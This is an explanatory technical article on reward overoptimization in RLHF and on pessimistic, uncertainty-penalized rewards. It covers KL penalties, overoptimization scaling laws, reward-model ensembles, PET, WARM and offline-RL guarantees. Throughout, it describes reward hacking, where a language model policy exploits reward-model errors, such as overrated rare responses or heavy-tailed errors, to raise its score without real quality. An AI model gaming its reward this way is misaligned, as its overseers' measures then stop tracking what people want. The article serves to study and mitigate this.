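# Penalizing uncertain rewards to limit how far a language model policy drifts

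## Why a policy drifts away from where its reward model can be trusted

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard method for fitting a language model to what people want. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model until its responses earn higher predicted scores. The predictions are never perfect, so training towards high scores also pushes the language model towards responses that score too high by mistake. Developers usually limit this by penalizing the language model for moving away from its starting point. Pessimism, an idea from offline reinforcement learning (learning from a fixed set of recorded data), instead lowers each response's reward according to how uncertain the reward model is about it.

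Researchers use the term "policy" for the language model being trained because it defines a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x. The reference policy, π₀, is the same model before reinforcement learning.

### Reward models and the KL penalty

The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, links scores to choices. If the reward model gives response y the score r(x, y), the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is

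P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

The predicted probability that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring response is 73% when it leads by 1 and 95% when it leads by 3, while equal scores give 50%. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected about 64,000 comparisons between summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. They added a single-number output to a language model, then trained it to minimize the average of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gives to the labeller's actual choice. Most reward models are still trained this way. They give each response a score but no measure of the evidence behind it, so a score of 2 based on thousands of similar labelled responses can't be distinguished from a score of 2 based on none.

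Maximizing this score alone has a degenerate solution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, even if the reward model were perfect. The usual objective therefore subtracts a cost:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]. Its unit is the nat, and the coefficient β sets the price per nat. The policy that maximizes J has a closed form:

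π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, move the reward inside the logarithm. For each prompt the objective then becomes −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β ln Z(x). The second term does not depend on the policy, and the first is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*. Korbak and colleagues read the result as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

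Suppose the score r in the closed form is the true reward v plus an error e. The factor exp(r/β) then splits into exp(v/β) · exp(e/β), so an error raises a response's probability exactly as much as the same amount of true reward would. Halving β squares both factors.

### The validated region

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave several reasons for the KL term, including keeping the policy from moving too far from "the range where r is valid". Stiennon and colleagues likewise wanted outputs that resembled the reward model's training data. The range where the reward model r is valid, called the validated region here, is the set of responses on which someone has checked its judgements against labels and found them accurate. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human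 Feedback*, also describe the problem as the policy drifting out of the region where the reward model is reliable.

Distance from the reference policy is a reasonable stand-in for distance from the region where the reward model has been validated, because the labelled responses usually come from the reference policy or something close to it. But that region can grow during training as labels are added, and the KL divergence doesn't take labels into account. Ziegler and colleagues collected new labels on samples from the changing policy and retrained the reward model as they went. For Reddit summaries, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on labels for the original model's samples. For simpler tasks, such as continuing a text in a positive tone, the extra labels made little difference.

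### Overoptimization and how it was measured

When a policy leaves the validated region, the score can keep rising while the true reward stalls or falls. This is overoptimization, and it is usually called reward hacking when the policy raises the score by exploiting errors in the reward. Stiennon and colleagues observed overoptimization when they trained policies at a range of KL coefficients and asked labellers to compare the outputs with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the outputs, but under stronger optimization the labellers' judgments diverged from the reward model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with them.

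Fitting a curve to this takes far more labels than people can cheaply supply. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores count as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score. Most later experiments on the subject use some version of this setup. By construction, it leaves out the error that comes from the gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

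Gao and colleagues optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and returns the one with the highest proxy score, which moves the output distribution by ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

R(d) = d (a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling,

R(d) = d (a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning,

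where a and b are fitted constants. Both curves rise and then turn down, the first at d = a/2b and the second at d = exp(a/b − 1). The best-of-n form was a real prediction: the researchers chose it on data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then held up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so their curves turned down later.

One of their examples illustrates the process. The question was what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 samples by proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Results for single prompts are noisy (the best of 30,000 was a passable answer about potholes), and the clean curve appears only in the average across prompts.

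Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants to different kinds of error. Random noise in the proxy wastes part of the optimization, which lowers a, but under simple assumptions it cannot make the gold score fall. They blame the fall mainly on failures outside the training distribution. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

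They varied the coefficient of the KL penalty and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the penalty. A higher coefficient made training settle earlier on the same curve, so its effect was much like stopping early. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to hyperparameters. Still, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reported a compatible result in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using smaller open models and deliberately noisy labels. A KL penalty on its own could eliminate overoptimization, but only at a strength that considerably lowered the gold score. Early stopping is useful if one knows when to stop, but it does not raise the peak gold score.

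The curve was first fitted to GPT-3 models, but it has held up in later work. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement learning form also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score.

How far to optimize depends on the amount of data, but Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, with M comparisons and a KL budget K, the gain in true reward can grow no faster than the square root of the smaller of K and ln M. The budget should therefore grow with ln M, since a smaller budget misses possible improvement and a larger one risks overoptimization. They tested the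 dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the peak gold score followed the square root of ln M with an R² of 0.992, though ln M itself fit almost as well (0.990). Under this rule, 500 times as much data raises the budget by only about 6 nats.

This is a better way to choose a budget than guessing, but it still gives one number for all responses. M is only the number of comparisons, regardless of where they lie.

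### What the KL divergence leaves out

Suppose the reference policy opens 5% of its responses with a certain phrase, and training makes the policy open every response with it, changing nothing else. Each response the policy now gives is 20 times as likely as before, so the KL divergence is ln 20, about 3.0 nats, even though the change may be harmless.

Now suppose there is a kind of bad response that the reward model badly overrates, and that the reference policy produces once in a million times. Training moves 1% of responses there. The KL divergence is

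0.01 · ln(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 · ln(0.99 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 ≈ 0.08 nats.

The harmless habit uses more than 36 times as much KL as the flaw. A budget of 1 nat would rule out the habit, but it is many times what the flaw needs. Gao and colleagues note more generally that some changes to a policy use up KL without affecting either reward, while tiny, well-aimed ones can alter behaviour substantially within a small budget.

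Suppose the reference policy gives a flawed response once in a million samples, and all other responses score the same. Under the optimum formula, that response makes up 1% of the policy's output once the reward model overrates it by about 9.2β, and half at about 13.8β. The formula doesn't show whether training will find the response. Ziegler and colleagues trained on 2 million sampled responses, and an unchanged reference policy would produce it about twice in that many samples. Training can find it more easily if similar responses also score well and shift the policy toward it.

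The KL penalty works very well against gibberish that is highly improbable under the reference policy. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for token sequences that a 7-billion-parameter reward model would score as highly as possible. Using the best one they found 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise average reward by less than 0.03. The troublesome flaws in a reward model involve text that is rare enough for labellers to have missed it, but common enough under the reference policy that producing it more often adds little KL divergence.

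Kwa and colleagues also showed in theory that if reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, some policies reach arbitrarily high scores with a KL divergence near zero and no gain in true quality. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the KL penalty keeps improving responses. The reward models they tested appeared light-tailed overall, but they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice.

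*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) found that a different measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence, often prevented reward hacking better than KL did. It grows with the square of the probability ratio. In the two examples above, it reverses the order, giving the phrase a penalty of 19 and the flaw a penalty of about 100. But it too depends only on the probabilities under the two policies, so a good response that the reference policy gives once in a million times would receive the same penalty as the flaw.

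### A penalty that differs by response

The alternative is to subtract a separate penalty u(x, y) from each score, large where the reward model had few labels to learn from and small where it had many. The policy then maximizes the expected value of r(x, y) − u(x, y), with or without a KL term. With the KL term, the optimum is π₀(y | x) · exp([r(x, y) − u(x, y)]/β), up to a normalizing constant, so a penalty equal to the reward model's error cancels that error exactly.

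Label counts suggest how this could separate the two examples. A dataset like that of Gao and colleagues, with 100,000 pairs, holds 200,000 responses. If they all come from the reference policy, about 10,000 open with the familiar phrase, and the expected number with the flaw is 0.2. A penalty that reflected the amount of evidence would be close to zero for the phrase and high for the flaw, and it would shrink as labels accumulate. In the simplest statistical case, where n independent labels bear on one score, the variance of the estimate falls as 1/n. Labelling a few hundred of the suspicious responses would lower either their scores or the penalty on them.

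This differs from adjusting β during training, which many systems do. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β could end at quite different KL divergences, and built a controller to hold the divergence at a target. The controller computes the relative gap between the current and target values, limits that gap to ±0.2, and multiplies β by one plus a tenth of it, so β changes by at most 2% per step. This scales the penalty on every departure from the reference policy by the same factor, so the phrase would still be penalized 36 times as heavily as the flaw. Kwa and colleagues suspect that, with heavy-tailed errors, a KL cap or target of this kind would leave true quality roughly where it started.

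In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) use one coefficient to control how far the policy may depart from the reference and another to control how cautiously to treat an uncertain reward. The two need not be equal. If the uncertainty about a score follows a normal distribution, the cautious reward is the mean estimate minus the variance divided by twice the second coefficient. The researchers add that this correction helps only if the variance reflects epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove.

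No one can observe that uncertainty directly, and a neural network's estimate of it, u, may be poor. The estimate could be high for responses that are merely unusual and low for familiar-looking ones that the reward model gets wrong. In that case, u would be just another measure of distance, and one that takes extra computation. The question is therefore whether u tracks the true error of the reward closely enough to beat a well-chosen KL budget.

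Even a good estimate of u may miss some errors. A common way to obtain u is to train several reward models and measure how much they disagree, which can't detect a mistake they all make. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward models favoured longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model ranked the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for human evaluators. Several models trained on the same comparisons could easily share this bias and agree, in which case a penalty based on their disagreement would not correct for it.

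## How reward uncertainty is estimated and turned into a penalty

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same task. Its members should give similar scores to responses that the training comparisons cover well, but they extrapolate differently to other responses. The spread of their scores can only reflect differences between the members, so the penalty depends on how the ensemble is built as well as on the formula applied to the scores.

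### What varies between ensemble members

Coste and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of one pretrained language model on the same comparisons with the same settings, changing only the random seed. The seed determines the order of the training data and the starting weights of the head, the small final layer that converts the model's internal representation of a response into a score. Each model added to the ensemble requires another fine-tuning run, which takes little compute compared with pretraining.

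Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also varied the pretraining. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Each pretraining seed changed the initial weights and the sample of text, since no run reached the end of the corpus. Reward models of the same size, trained for the same task, were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For Reddit summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But they disagreed on responses unlike the training data, and disagreed more when they came from different pretraining runs. An ensemble whose members share a pretrained model therefore understates the uncertainty, but few developers could afford to pretrain a large model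 five times to measure it.

Another option is to vary the data by bootstrapping, which trains each member on a random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement and as large as the original set. Each sample contains about 63% of the distinct comparisons, so a score that depends on a few labels will change from member to member. However, each member learns from fewer distinct comparisons. Coste and colleagues gave all their members the full dataset because smaller training sets lead to higher validation loss and poorer performance.

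Five full-size members need about five times the memory and computation of one. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this increase by freezing the pretrained weights and training a small correction to each weight matrix, written as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the correction has 65,536 trainable numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix.

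Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, gave each member its own adapters and found that the resulting ensemble measured uncertainty poorly. They suspect that members stay too alike when each learns only a small update to shared weights. They therefore stack the members' thin matrices and add a training term that favours a large nuclear norm, the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values. The nuclear norm is a practical substitute for the matrix's rank, which is lowest when the members are identical and highest when they are linearly independent. The term makes the members differ, but it depends only on their weights, so it has this effect whether or not labels are scarce. The rest of the loss fits only the members' average score to the comparisons, so some of the spread in the members'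 scores may come from the diversity term rather than from missing data.

Separate heads on a shared language model need even less compute. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, trained three linear heads on one model, used the lowest of their scores as the reward, and reported results similar to those of three separate reward models. Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026), in *RewardUQ*, put small neural-network heads on a frozen language model and added a term that pulls each head's weights towards that head's own random starting point. The heads converge on the same answer where the comparisons determine the weights and keep their random differences elsewhere, so the spread of their scores depends directly on the data. However, the spread can't reveal an error in the representation that the heads share.

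Yang and colleagues compared head ensembles and LoRA ensembles with two other methods: a Bayesian linear head, and dropout, which runs one network several times with random parts switched off. Each method gave every response an interval of plausible scores. When the intervals of two responses didn't overlap, the study's ranking score rewarded a correct prediction of which was better and penalized a wrong one. No method won consistently across model sizes and datasets. The starting model mattered more, and methods that read a frozen representation did much better on language models that had already gone through reward training on about 26 million comparisons. Gains diminished as models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They deliberately tested the estimates without training any policy on them, so the results don't show which method makes the best penalty.

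### Mean, worst case and variance penalty

Coste and colleagues tested three rules for combining the scores R₁, …, R_k of k members into one reward:

Mean: R̄ = (1/k) Σ Rᵢ

Worst-case optimization (WCO): min Rᵢ

Uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO): R̄ − λ · (1/k) Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)²

The sum in the UWO formula, divided by k, is the variance of the scores, and the coefficient λ controls how heavily that variance is penalized. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the median score and the mean score minus one standard deviation.

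Suppose that five members score response A at 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and response B at 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2.

| Rule | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 2.0 | B |
| Median | 1.0 | 3.0 | B |
| WCO | 0.9 | −2.0 | A |
| UWO with λ = 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | A |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.9 | 0.0 | A |

B has a variance of 4, so UWO subtracts 2.0 from its mean of 2.0. A has a variance of 0.004, so UWO subtracts almost nothing from its mean. With a λ below about 0.25, UWO would pick B as well. The one low score does not affect the median, so using the median protects against a faulty member but does not penalize disagreement among members.

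WCO and UWO are right to prefer A if the four high scores for B share a flaw, but if the low score is the mistake, they have given up a good response. WCO's reward can't exceed the true reward as long as at least one member doesn't overestimate it, but one member that wrongly gives a low score is enough to rule out a response.

WCO has no coefficient to tune, but its penalty grows with the number of ensemble members, even when the underlying uncertainty stays the same. If the members' scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of five 1.16, and the lowest of ten 1.54.

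In UWO, doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so a λ that works for one reward model may be far too high or too low for another. A penalty on the standard deviation would only double, in step with the mean. Zhai and colleagues use this kind of penalty but subtract the average uncertainty of all responses seen so far, so a response with less uncertainty than usual gets a small bonus. They also keep a KL penalty with its own coefficient.

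### Giving the members a common zero

WCO and UWO compare the members' scores directly, but raw Bradley-Terry scores aren't comparable across members. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on score differences, so adding any constant C(x) to all of a member's scores for prompt x leaves its predictions and training loss unchanged. Different members may end up with different constants.

In the example, suppose that the fifth member's scores for this prompt were all 5 points higher. A's scores would be 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 6.0, and B's would all be 3. The fifth member would still score A 3 points above B, but the members would now disagree mainly about A instead of B. WCO would give A 0.9 and B 3.0, UWO would give A about 0 and B 3.0, and both would now pick B. The difference between the two means would still be 1.0, because the shift raises both means by 1 point.

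Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constants with an extra term in the training loss:

L = average of −ln P + η · average of [r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻)]²

Here y⁺ is the response the labeller chose, y⁻ is the one they rejected, and η is a small positive number. Adding C to both scores doesn't change −ln P but changes their sum by 2C, so only one value of C brings the sum to zero. Every member's scores are then relative to roughly the midpoint of the labelled pairs. Yang and colleagues call this a crucial step that practitioners often overlook, since arbitrary constants can inflate the standard deviation across members. Reward models trained on ratings of single responses, such as whether a summary is factual, don't need this step.

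The term acts only on prompts in the training data. On a new prompt, each member's zero point depends on how that member generalizes, so some of the spread may still come from differences in the constant, which don't affect which response is better.

### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami and colleagues derive the mean, WCO and UWO from a single expression. They treat the reward of a response as a random variable with distribution p. For an ensemble of K members, p gives each member's score a probability of 1/K. They then ask which single number, the effective reward, should replace this distribution in training.

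Their cautious answer imagines an opponent who may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, at a cost of β per nat of KL divergence from p:

r̃ = minimum over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }

To find the minimum, let C be the average of exp(−r/β) under p, and let Q* be the distribution p · exp(−r/β) / C, which shifts probability towards low scores. Then r equals −β ln(Q*/p) − β ln C. Substituting this for r turns the expression in braces into β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β ln C. The divergence is never negative and reaches zero when Q equals Q*, which leaves

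r̃ = −β ln E[exp(−r/β)].

For response B at β = 1, the opponent puts 97% of the weight on the single low score, which lowers the average reward to −1.87. Adding the opponent's penalty of 1.45 for shifting the weight gives an effective reward of about −0.42.

The familiar rules appear as β changes. When β is very large, any shift is too expensive, Q stays at p, and the effective reward is the mean. When β approaches zero, shifts are free, all the weight moves to the lowest score, and the result is WCO. In between, the expression expands into a series:

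r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

where μ is the mean, σ² is the variance and κ₃ measures skew. For a normal distribution, everything after the variance term is zero. What remains is UWO with λ = 1/(2β).

The scores for B are far from normal, and the truncated formula departs from the exact one:

| β | Exact effective reward of B | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
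| 1 | −0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | −1.20 | −2.00 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −6.00 |

A's value stays between 0.99 and 1.00 throughout. At moderate values of β, the variance formula penalizes B too little because it ignores that the outlying score is low. At small values, it penalizes B too much. The −6 at β = 0.25 is far below every member's score, so no weighted average of the five scores could produce it. Hahami and colleagues divide by K − 1 when they estimate the variance, which raises the variance to 5 and lowers the result to −8. They suggest adding the skew term when scores are lopsided, but for B at β = 1 this moves the estimate from 0 to −2, further from the exact value.

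This derivation is cautious because it includes an opponent. Hahami and colleagues also extend the Bayesian reading of the KL-penalized objective to an uncertain reward by averaging over the uncertainty, without an opponent. They get β ln E[exp(r/β)], the same expression with its signs reversed. At β = 1 it gives B an effective reward of 2.78, well above the mean, because the exponential weights a possible high score more than a possible low one. The Bayesian reading of RLHF therefore doesn't justify pessimism by itself. The usual justification is that optimization tends to favour overrated responses.

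### Choosing the coefficient with only five members

In principle, a developer could use the formula to calculate λ as 1/(2β) from the β of the KL penalty, instead of choosing it separately. Experiments haven't done this. Coste and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01 with reinforcement learning, which would make λ 50 and B's reward −198, but the λ they found best for best-of-n sampling was 0.5. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen λ may compensate for variances that don't match the real uncertainty. If so, developers have to find the best λ by experiment, as they do the best KL coefficient.

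Variance estimates from a small ensemble are also imprecise. For normally distributed scores, the relative error of a variance estimated from K members is √(2/(K − 1)). This is about 71% with five members and 47% with ten, and reducing it to 10% would require 201. Such errors hardly matter when comparing A with B, because their variances differ by a factor of 1,000, but they could easily reverse the order of two responses whose variances differ by half.

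With few ensemble members, the exact formula overestimates the effective reward on average, and at small β it depends almost entirely on the lowest score. Hahami and colleagues therefore recommend the variance formula as a default, but in their example with eight high scores and two low ones, it gives a penalized reward below the lowest score. Ensembles are meant to catch cases where a minority of members give low scores, so it seems sensible at least to keep the penalized reward from falling below the lowest member's score.

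All these rules also weight every member equally. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, use unequal weights for process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning by the chance that it leads to a correct answer. They train a small network on held-out data to predict which members are reliable for a given partial solution. They multiply each member's weight by exp(−r/β), the same shift towards low scores as in Q*, and use the weighted average as the reward. Unlike Hahami and colleagues, they don't add back the penalty for the shift. With equal starting weights, their rule would give B −1.87 at β = 1 instead of −0.42.

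### Reward models that output a distribution

A single reward model can also supply the distribution p. In a Bayesian last layer, the score is a weighted sum of the features in the language model's final representation, and the method keeps a normal distribution over the weights instead of one best estimate. The score is then normally distributed too, so the variance formula is exact. The variance is high for responses whose features the labelled comparisons barely covered. Computing the variance takes one pass through the language model and one matrix multiplication, while a full ensemble needs a pass for each member.

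Hahami and colleagues describe two further designs. Dorka (2024) uses quantile regression to learn the whole distribution of the reward, which may have several peaks, and trains the policy on its lower quantiles. To learn the 10% quantile, quantile regression penalizes a prediction that is too high nine times as much as one that is too low by the same amount. If B's five scores were draws from such a distribution, the 10% quantile would be −2 and the median 3. Sun and colleagues (2025) generalize the Bradley-Terry formula so that the model outputs a distribution over rewards, and they penalize the policy for the width of that distribution.

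Learning a width from comparisons is problematic because the width can reflect noise in the labels. If two responses differ by exactly 2 points, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that labellers prefer the better one 88% of the time. If the difference instead has a mean of 2 and a variance of 8, the prediction falls to about 73%. A model can therefore fit inconsistent labels better by widening its distributions. Yang and colleagues classify reward models that predict a mean and a variance in this way as measuring label noise. If a thousand labellers split evenly over a joke, the model would give it a wide distribution, even though a thousand more labels would change nothing. On unfamiliar text, the model has had no labels from which to learn the right width.

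Ordinary comparison data make this worse because they record only which response won, so a preference held by 51% of people can get the same label as one held by 99%. Hahami and colleagues recommend collecting degrees of confidence, which AI judges can easily supply, and training with a loss that preserves them.

### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, skip the uncertainty estimate and train low scores into the reward model itself. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it to minimize

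V_r(best-of-n under r) − V_r(reference policy) + β · L(r).

V_r is the average score that reward model r gives to a policy's responses, and L(r) is the usual loss on the labelled comparisons. In each step, PET runs best-of-n sampling with the current reward model, then adjusts that model to lower the winning response's score relative to the scores of the reference policy's responses, while keeping its predictions on the comparisons accurate. The coefficient β here weights accuracy rather than KL divergence, so a higher value means less pessimism. Because the objective uses only relative scores, adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change it.

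The comparisons determine how far a response's score can fall. If B resembles nothing in the data, lowering its score does not increase L(r), so the score drops until another response scores higher. Lowering the score makes the model mispredict the comparisons that support B, if there are many of them. Best-of-n sampling also simplifies the training. Adversarial methods of this type normally train a policy and a reward model against each other, which is often unstable. Here the best policy against r is always known, because no way of choosing among the n samples can score higher under r than picking the one r scores highest.

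On Reddit summaries, PET raised the win rate of best-of-n sampling against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning on the pessimistic reward with no KL penalty. The policy moved far from the data but still performed about as well as the leading alternatives, or better. They argue that adding a KL penalty to pessimism is excessive because it rules out good policies just for being far from the data.

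PET can directly lower the scores only of responses that appear in its samples. With 64 samples per prompt, a flaw that occurs once in a million responses would turn up for about one prompt in 16,000. Fine-tuning would rarely correct it directly, and the policy could still find it during the reinforcement learning that follows, unless the lower scores given to similar responses carried over.

### Averaging the weights instead of comparing the scores

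*WARM* (weight averaged reward models; Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) uses several reward models but does not measure their disagreement. It fine-tunes M reward models from one pretrained language model, varying the data order, learning rate and dropout, and in some versions starting from different checkpoints of the earlier supervised training. It then averages their weights into a single network, which takes no more compute to run than one of the M models.

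Averaging the weights of two neural networks normally produces a network that performs poorly. WARM can average its fine-tuned models because their shared pretraining keeps them close enough together that a weighted average of two models has an accuracy at least as high as the same weighted average of their individual accuracies. This does not hold for networks trained from scratch, so WARM can't use separately pretrained models, which Eisenstein and colleagues found to be the most diverse.

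Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging reward models' weights is more robust to wrong labels than averaging their scores. Each run memorizes mislabelled examples in its own way, so averaging the weights mostly preserves what the runs have in common, while averaging the scores keeps the memorized errors. A policy trained with their weight-averaged reward model (WARM) beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time, according to their automatic judge. Averaging more models delayed overoptimization, but the true reward, as measured by a separate control model, still fell eventually.

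The averaged network gives only one score per response, which loses the information about uncertainty, as Hahami and colleagues point out. Ramé and colleagues describe WARM as approximating the average of the members' scores. On that basis, response B would get roughly 2.0 and beat A, and the score would not show that one of the five models had given B a −2.

Google DeepMind's Gemma Team reports in *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) that it used an improved version of WARM, with reward models trained on human feedback, in the reinforcement learning stage for its released Gemma 3 models, which have 1 to 27 billion parameters. The same stage rewarded code that ran correctly and right answers to mathematics problems, so we can't tell from Gemma 3's benchmark scores how much averaging the reward models' weights contributed.

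## What the theory of pessimism proves and what it assumes

Pessimism guarantees that a policy trained on the penalized scores will be nearly as good as any policy whose responses have small penalties, as long as the penalty on every response is at least as large as the error in its score. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) proves this for offline reinforcement learning in general, including problems with a long sequence of decisions. The proof is short for RLHF, which usually treats a whole response as one decision.

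### The guarantee in three steps

Let r(x, y) be the estimated reward, v(x, y) the true reward and G(x, y) an error margin. E_π stands for the average over the responses of policy π, so the policy's true value is V(π) = E_π[v]. Suppose that

|r(x, y) − v(x, y)| ≤ G(x, y) for every prompt and response,

and that π̂ is the policy with the highest average of r − G. Then for any comparison policy π,

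V(π̂) ≥ V(π) − 2 E_π[G].

1. The margin covers the error, so r − G never exceeds v. Therefore V(π̂) ≥ E_π̂[r − G].
2. The learned policy maximizes the penalized reward, so E_π̂[r − G] ≥ E_π[r − G].
3. The estimate r is at least v − G, so E_π[r − G] ≥ V(π) − 2 E_π[G].

The bound no longer includes the margin on the learned policy's own responses. Without the penalty, that margin remains. A policy that maximizes r alone is guaranteed only V(π̂) ≥ V(π) − E_π[G] − E_π̂[G], and nothing keeps the last term small. Jin and colleagues trace this to a spurious correlation. The policy and the errors in r come from the same data, so the policy tends to pick responses whose errors happen to be positive, even if the errors average zero over all responses.

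Step 1 needs the margin to cover overestimates on any response the learned policy might produce. Step 3 concerns underestimates, and only on the comparison policy's responses. A margin that is far too large on bad responses therefore doesn't weaken the guarantee, but one that is too small on a single overrated response can break it.

Steps 1 and 2 also work for any score s that never exceeds the true reward, and the shortfall is then at most E_π[v − s]. This covers WCO if the lowest score in the ensemble never exceeds the true reward.

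Adding a KL penalty with coefficient β to the objective raises the bound by at most β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where π is the comparison policy and π₀ is the reference policy that training starts from. This term is zero when the two policies are the same, so the trained policy can be worse than the reference policy by at most twice the average margin on the reference policy's responses. That average should be small if the labelled responses came from the reference policy.

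In problems with several decisions, the margins add up over the steps. The argument also applies to planning in a learned simulator, where G must bound the effect of the simulator's errors.

### One well-tested option against a hundred lucky ones

A bandit is a choice among options with unknown average rewards. Suppose each trial gives a reward of 0 or 1. One option has been tried 1,000 times and averaged 0.6. A hundred others have been tried once each, and each has a true mean of 0.3.

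The chance that none of the hundred gave a reward of 1 on its only trial is 0.7¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10¹⁶. Around 30 of them will have a perfect average of 1.0, so a rule that picks the highest average will almost surely pick one of these and get an expected reward of 0.3 instead of about 0.6.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent observations can stray from its true mean. For K options, it gives the margin

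G(a) = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2n_a) ),

where n_a is the number of trials of option a and δ is the chance that any of the K margins fails. With 101 options and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.064 after 1,000 trials and 2.04 after one. The lower bounds are 0.54 for the well-tested option and 1 − 2.04 = −1.04 for the lucky ones, so pessimism picks the well-tested option. The −1.04 is below any possible reward, but raising it to 0 wouldn't change the choice.

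In this example, the theorem limits the shortfall against the well-tested option to 2 × 0.064, or about 0.13. Against an option with one trial the limit is 4.1, which is uninformative because the shortfall can't exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. If one of the hundred options were excellent, a pessimistic rule would not choose it until it had been tried more often. An option that gave a reward of 1 every time would overtake the well-tested one after 20 trials.

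### Covering one good policy instead of every policy

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, express the data requirement as a coverage coefficient C. C is the largest ratio, over all responses, of a response's probability under the comparison policy to its share of the data. If the data come from the comparison policy itself, C is 1. For a bandit with N trials, the lower-confidence-bound rule falls short of the best option by an amount proportional to √(C/N), up to a logarithmic factor. Reaching the same shortfall therefore takes about 100 times as much data when C is 100 as when C is 1.

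Earlier theory typically assumed a limit on C for every possible policy. That assumption fails for language models because no dataset covers all possible text. With pessimism, C has to be small only for one good policy, and nobody needs to know in advance which policy that is. In the earlier example, a certain phrase opens 5% of the reference policy's responses, and a flawed response appears once in a million. If the data come from the reference policy, C is 20 for a policy that always opens with the phrase and 1,000,000 for one that always gives the flawed response. The large C for the second policy does not affect the guarantee relative to the first.

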